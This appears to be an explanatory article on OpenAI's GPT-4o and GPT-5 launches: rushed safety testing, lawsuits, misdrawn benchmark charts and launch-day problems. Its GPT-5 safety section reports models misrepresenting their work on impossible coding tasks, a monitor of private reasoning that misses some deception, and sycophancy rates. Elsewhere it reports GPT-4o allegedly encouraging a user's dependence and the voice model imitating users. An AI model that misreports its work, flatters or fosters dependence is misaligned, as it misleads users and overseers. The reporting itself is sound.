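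The full system card followed on 8 August, nine days after the voice test began. Outside testing had run from early March to late June, continuing for weeks after the text features came out. In rare cases the model had started imitating the user's voice. In one recording it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's. The delay in releasing the voice feature gave OpenAI time to deal with this serious fault. It added a second system that cuts off any output straying from the preset voices, and said this caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests.

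### One week of tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the Preparedness tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week. He said this was enough to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". He had seen the problem coming in April and had agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also did practice runs and had human evaluators ready in several cities. OpenAI's spokesperson,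 Lindsey Held, said the launch had been stressful but the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future.

Both accounts say the testing took a week, but they differ on whether that was enough. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, because it meant the tests could change what the company released. But a team with a week to run its tests has little time to investigate a surprising result, and a party already scheduled makes it harder to report one. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling far more capable AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

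### The lawsuits

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County, on ten counts that include deceptive practices and negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI moved the GPT-4o launch up to the day before Google's, "making proper safety testing impossible", and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

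Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025, makes the same allegations in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*. She claims that OpenAI planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 until Altman learned of Google's plans, and that the model encouraged Alice's emotional dependence and despair.

Some of these allegations have more support than others. An OpenAI staff member confirmed the week of testing. TechRadar's *Six major ChatGPT updates OpenAI unveiled at its Spring Update* noted that the stream took place 24 hours before Google's developer conference, which fits the claim about Google but doesn't prove it. The Post's article does not mention an earlier schedule or Altman overruling anyone. Carrier also contrasts the week with more than six months of safety evaluation for GPT-4. That comparison is unfair, because the week covered only the Preparedness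 tests, and outside experts had been testing GPT-4o since March.

Florida also accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, eight months before the suit, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Held directly denied the charge of rushed testing in a 2024 statement.

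Even if the plaintiffs prove that OpenAI rushed the launch, they would still have to connect the missing weeks of testing to the harm. Carrier's own account makes this difficult, because she says that ChatGPT answered Alice appropriately throughout 2024 and blames later updates to GPT-4o for the change. The Preparedness tests also covered other dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a longer round of them might well have missed a chatbot's effect on a lonely or suicidal user. When OpenAI replaced the voice in 2026, its safety tests covered self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on AI.

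## GPT-5, August 2025: the misdrawn charts and the charge of hype

Almost two years and five months passed between the launches of GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *GPT-5*, a scathing piece on the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalled that people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances, and he thought that many sincerely expected GPT-5 to be AGI. Altman raised expectations further by posting a still from the Star Wars film *Rogue One*. The post got almost six million views. In the forum thread *Release of GPT-5*, one member hoped to see a hard reasoning test "demolished", while another suspected that OpenAI would give an incremental model a new name.

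An earlier stream had given people a reason for caution. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and announced that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, according to The Decoder. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. When Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Both figures are genuine, but the test conditions differed. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used far more computing power per problem (Gülen, 2025). The released model also differed from the preview, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, where Epoch used 290.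 OpenAI had also funded the benchmark, a fact that became public only on the day of the preview. Neither score is comparable with current ones, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Even so, 10% was a large advance over earlier models, though smaller than the one OpenAI had announced in December.

### What OpenAI showed on 7 August

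Altman opened by comparing GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. He said GPT-5 was like "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", according to the machine transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*. Chen then explained the main change to ChatGPT. Users had previously chosen between models that answered quickly and models that reasoned first. Now a "router" would automatically send easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. Free users would get GPT-5 as well.

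Elaine Ya Le asked GPT-5 to explain why aircraft wings are shaped as they are, and then to illustrate the explanation with an animation. GPT-5 wrote nearly 400 lines of code in about two minutes, and the animation ran. Christina Kim had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write a eulogy for ChatGPT's older models, which OpenAI was about to retire, and preferred GPT-5's.

Yann Dubois asked for a web app to teach his partner French, including a game in which a mouse eats cheese. He ran the same prompt in several browser tabs because, he said, the answers vary a lot. The first app worked, and he liked parts of the next one less. The demonstration was unusually candid because the audience could see some of the variation, not just the best result.

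In the second half, Brockman introduced demonstrations for developers. Brian Fioca gave GPT-5 a bug that o3 had failed to fix, and said he had already tried it with GPT-5 before the show. Adi Ganesh had it build a finance dashboard in about five minutes, and showed a 3D castle game that he had generated in advance to save time. Michael Truell, head of the coding company Cursor, set GPT-5 to work on a three-week-old bug in OpenAI's own software library. He thought its changes looked "roughly correct", and he and Brockman agreed to add them to the library after the show, so viewers did not see whether the fix worked.

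### The wrong explanation of a wing

GPT-5's first answer on stage contained a mistake. It wrote that air going over the curved top of a wing has farther to travel in the same time, so it moves faster, which lowers the pressure and produces lift. Faster air does have lower pressure here, but nothing forces the air above the wing to reach the back edge at the same moment as the air below, and it actually gets there first.

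Marcus reported that a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, had "brutally dissected" the demonstration. Specialists had rejected the equal transit explanation of lift long before GPT-5 repeated it. NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* calls it "one of the most widely circulated, incorrect explanations". According to the University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing*, Holger Babinsky, a Cambridge professor who made a short video to correct it, said 95% of his audiences had heard it and only a handful knew it was wrong.

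The mistake appears even in some textbooks and would be excusable in ordinary use. But Altman had promised a PhD-level expert in anything a few minutes earlier, and Le had presented the answer as help for a parent with a child's physics homework. While the animation was being built, she read out a note GPT-5 had generated about making sure the physics was accurate. As with GPT-4's tax bill, nobody on stage noticed the problem.

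### One wrong bar and one wrong number

About five minutes into the stream, Max Schwarzer showed a chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A model solves a problem if its code change passes the project's tests. FlowingData, a site about data visualisation, pointed out that the bar for o3's 69.1% was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o's 30.8%. The bar for GPT-5's score without thinking, 52.8%, was taller than o3's.

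Someone may have mistakenly given o3's bar the same height as GPT-4o's, which would explain both oddities. The table shows heights relative to the tallest bar, set at 100, on the assumption that every bar except o3's was drawn to scale.

| Model | Score | Correct height | Height on the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 74.9% | 100 | 100 |
| o3 | 69.1% | 92 | 41 |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 52.8% | 70 | 70 |
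| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 41 | 41 |

GPT-5's score was 8% higher than o3's, but its bar was almost two and a half times as tall, so a lead of 5.8 percentage points looked like one of 44. The chart also hid that GPT-5 did much worse than o3 when it didn't think first. Michelle Pokrass later read out the two scores, 74.9% and 69.1%, which gave listeners a better idea of the gap.

The other faulty chart showed deception rates and appeared about half an hour into the livestream. On tasks that tempt a model to misreport its work, the slide listed a rate of 50.0% for GPT-5 and 47.4% for o3, yet GPT-5's bar was much shorter. GPT-5's bar was drawn correctly but mislabeled. The chart in OpenAI's written post gives GPT-5's rate as 16.5%, which the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) rounds to 0.17. At that rate, GPT-5's bar should be about a third as tall as o3's.

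Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reported that the charts had made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was. This is wrong, because the label on the deception slide made GPT-5 look slightly more deceptive than o3. Since the misdrawn coding bar made GPT-5 look better but the mislabelled deception bar made it look worse, the errors fit carelessness better than a plan to mislead.

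Altman called the misdrawn charts a "mega chart screwup" on X, and OpenAI staff apologised for an "unintentional chart crime". On Reddit he wrote that "we screwed up the bar charts in the livestream overnight" and that another slide had wrong numbers. He blamed human error by people who "were working late and were very tired". According to VentureBeat, he also said that the blog post and system card were accurate, but Tech.co reported that OpenAI had edited the blog post to correct its charts. It is unclear whether the post's charts were correct when first published.

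OpenAI has not explained who made the slides or with what software. Marcus called them "vibe-coded graphs", implying that an AI model had produced them, but he offered no evidence. Charting software normally sets each bar's height from its number, so somebody may have adjusted the bars or typed the labels by hand. Manual editing would fit Altman's account of last-minute work, though it wouldn't rule out a chatbot's involvement. Either way, OpenAI showed both slides to a huge audience without anyone comparing the bars with their labels. Fortune (2026) found that scores in OpenAI's post for a later launch, GPT-6 Astra, changed within hours of publication.

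### How much the 74.9% was worth

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) discloses that the correct number comes from only 477 of the 500 problems, the ones OpenAI had validated on its own systems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, leaving out some problems was "fairly common practice" among developers, and Epoch itself used only 484.

GPT-5 would have scored about 71% on the full set if it had failed all 23 missing problems, and about 76% if it had solved them all. The omission hardly affects the comparison with o3, because OpenAI says it used the same subset for all its runs. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, so GPT-5's lead was only 0.4 points, which is far too small to be reliable without the missing problems.

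OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. OpenAI also found that leading models could recall details of some problems, or the original human-written fixes, from their training data.

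Bad tests lower scores, while memorised answers raise them. OpenAI checked later models for memorised answers but did not estimate the effect on GPT-5's score. The 74.9% score is therefore decent evidence that GPT-5 was better than o3 at this kind of task, but poor evidence of what share of real software problems it could solve.

### Safety on stage and in the system card

OpenAI spent more time on safety in this stream than in the previous two. Saachi Jain, who led safety training, said that GPT-5 was "significantly less deceptive" than o3 and o4-mini. She also explained a new training method called safe completions. Older models judged a request and either answered fully or refused. Her example was a question about igniting a material used in fireworks, which someone might ask before a display or before an attack. o3 answered when the question was neutral in tone and full of technical detail,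 but refused to give the same information when the user's aim was plainer. GPT-5 is supposed to focus on whether its own answer would be safe. In the example, it declined to give instructions, explained why, and directed the user to safety guidelines and the manufacturer's manual.

The system card supports Jain's claim about deception and describes how OpenAI tested it. For the figures on the faulty slide, OpenAI gave models coding tasks they could not complete, for instance because they lacked network access, and counted how often they misrepresented what they had done. In another test, which removed the images from questions about images, the share of deceptive answers fell from 87% with o3 to 9% with GPT-5.

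Those tests make deception more likely, so the rates in ordinary use are lower. OpenAI used an automated monitor to read the models' private reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of ChatGPT use, and it flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. In a validation set, about a fifth of the responses the monitor flagged were not deceptive, and it missed about a sixth of the deceptive ones. OpenAI wrote that its "mitigations are not perfect" and called the remaining deception concerning.

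A bigger limitation is that all these results are for the thinking version. Jain said only "GPT5", so viewers had no way of knowing this. The fast version answers most questions in ChatGPT, and OpenAI says that models that don't write out their reasoning may have similar problems that are much harder to study. The fast version also did worse than GPT-4o on some safety tests, including one for threatening hate speech. It was also less resistant when users tried to override its instructions.

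No presenter mentioned biological weapons, although OpenAI was treating the thinking model as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it thought the model was close to being able to and added extra safeguards. After complaints that GPT-4o's tests had been squeezed into a week, more than 400 outside testers had also done over 5,000 hours of work. Leaving all this out of a launch stream is understandable, but the audience heard about the safety improvements and little about the remaining risks.

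### The cancer patient

Altman introduced the health segment by calling GPT-5 "the best model ever for health". His guests were Felipe Millon, who works at OpenAI, and his wife Carolina, who had been diagnosed with three different cancers in one week at age 39. She received the first diagnosis in a biopsy report full of jargon, and used ChatGPT to translate it three hours before she could speak to her doctor. Later her doctors disagreed about whether she should have radiation and left the choice to her. She said ChatGPT had explained the risks and benefits more thoroughly than a doctor could in a 30-minute consultation.

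The account was moving, and understanding one's own diagnosis is a real benefit, but it offered little evidence about GPT-5. Carolina had made her decisions with earlier models. The couple had since given GPT-5 the original biopsy questions, and Felipe, who had an obvious interest in the launch going well, said it now suggested what to ask the doctor and which results were still to come.

OpenAI had better evidence in the system card. On the hard part of HealthBench, a test OpenAI built with 250 physicians, the thinking model scored 46.2%, up from 31.6% for o3. The card also warns that the models "are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease". Altman opened the segment by saying that people sometimes got "a life-saving diagnosis" from ChatGPT, and nobody repeated the card's warning during it. Brockman had been more careful in 2023, when he told viewers to check GPT-4's tax calculation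 with a professional.

### The first day and the return of GPT-4o

Many people found GPT-5 worse at first than the stream had led them to expect. The part of the router that switched between models failed for much of the day, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", VentureBeat reported. Users posted examples of its basic errors, including a wrong solution to 5.9 = x + 5.11.

A researcher writing for the United Nations University later gave GPT-5 a similar equation, 10.9 = x + 10.11, in Microsoft's office software. GPT-5 answered −0.21 in one mode, but in another it wrote a short program and got the correct answer, 0.79. The researcher suspected that routing explained the difference. If so, routing was a drawback of the design as well as a launch-day fault, because users who got a bad answer couldn't easily tell which model had produced it.

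OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o and four other models in ChatGPT at once. The presenters had marked their retirement with a light-hearted eulogy, but some users were grieving. One wrote on Reddit, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning", according to Fortune (2025). Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. The day after the launch, Altman said that paying Plus subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later told reporters that the company had "definitely" made mistakes in the rollout, but insisted that only a very small percentage of users had such intense relationships with a model.

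Part of what people missed may have been the old model's flattery, since OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter users less. The company reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them, and acknowledged in the launch post that the change could make users less satisfied. Reducing flattery was a good reason to change the model, but it didn't justify removing the old one without warning.

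### Was GPT-5 overhyped?

Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He said it was barely better than xAI's month-old Grok 4, and worse on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. He noted that on Polymarket, a betting site, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. He also conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his questions correctly.

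The betting odds are weak support for his case, because they also reflected what traders thought of OpenAI's rivals. The claim of "PhD-level" expertise in "anything" is easier to test, and OpenAI's own documents contradict it. They show that GPT-5 was at expert level in some things but not others. According to the launch post, GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases across more than 40 occupations. In the system card's test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, 19 scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42%, and every model scored lower. In a different test, on problems in virology experiments, every model beat the median expert.

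Early testers were more favourable, though many had some connection with OpenAI. Truell called GPT-5 the smartest coding model his company had tried, but he was launching it in his own product that day. Willison, who had disclosed his paid preview, also liked it. Platformer's judgement may carry more weight because its writer's partner works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. The writer found GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding and creative writing, and often faster.

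Accuracy also improved substantially. With web search on, the thinking model produced 78% fewer responses containing a major factual error than o3, and the fast model produced 44% fewer than GPT-4o. An AI model graded the responses, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time. The improvement was much smaller on short factual questions without web search, where the thinking model answered 40% incorrectly, compared with 46% for o3. People who mostly asked such questions would have had little reason to notice a difference.

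The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* judged GPT-5 state of the art in most respects but not a step change, and added that people shouldn't have expected one. That seems about right, although Altman had done a lot to raise expectations. The jump from GPT-4 also looked smaller because OpenAI had released o3 in between. Free users who had never had access to OpenAI's best reasoning models probably gained more than subscribers already using o3.

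Marcus went further and argued that GPT-5 showed large language models had hit a wall. Later models have not supported this claim. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 derived and proved a new result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, as Dubach recounts in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who had been curious about the problem for fifteen years, called the formulas "strikingly simple".
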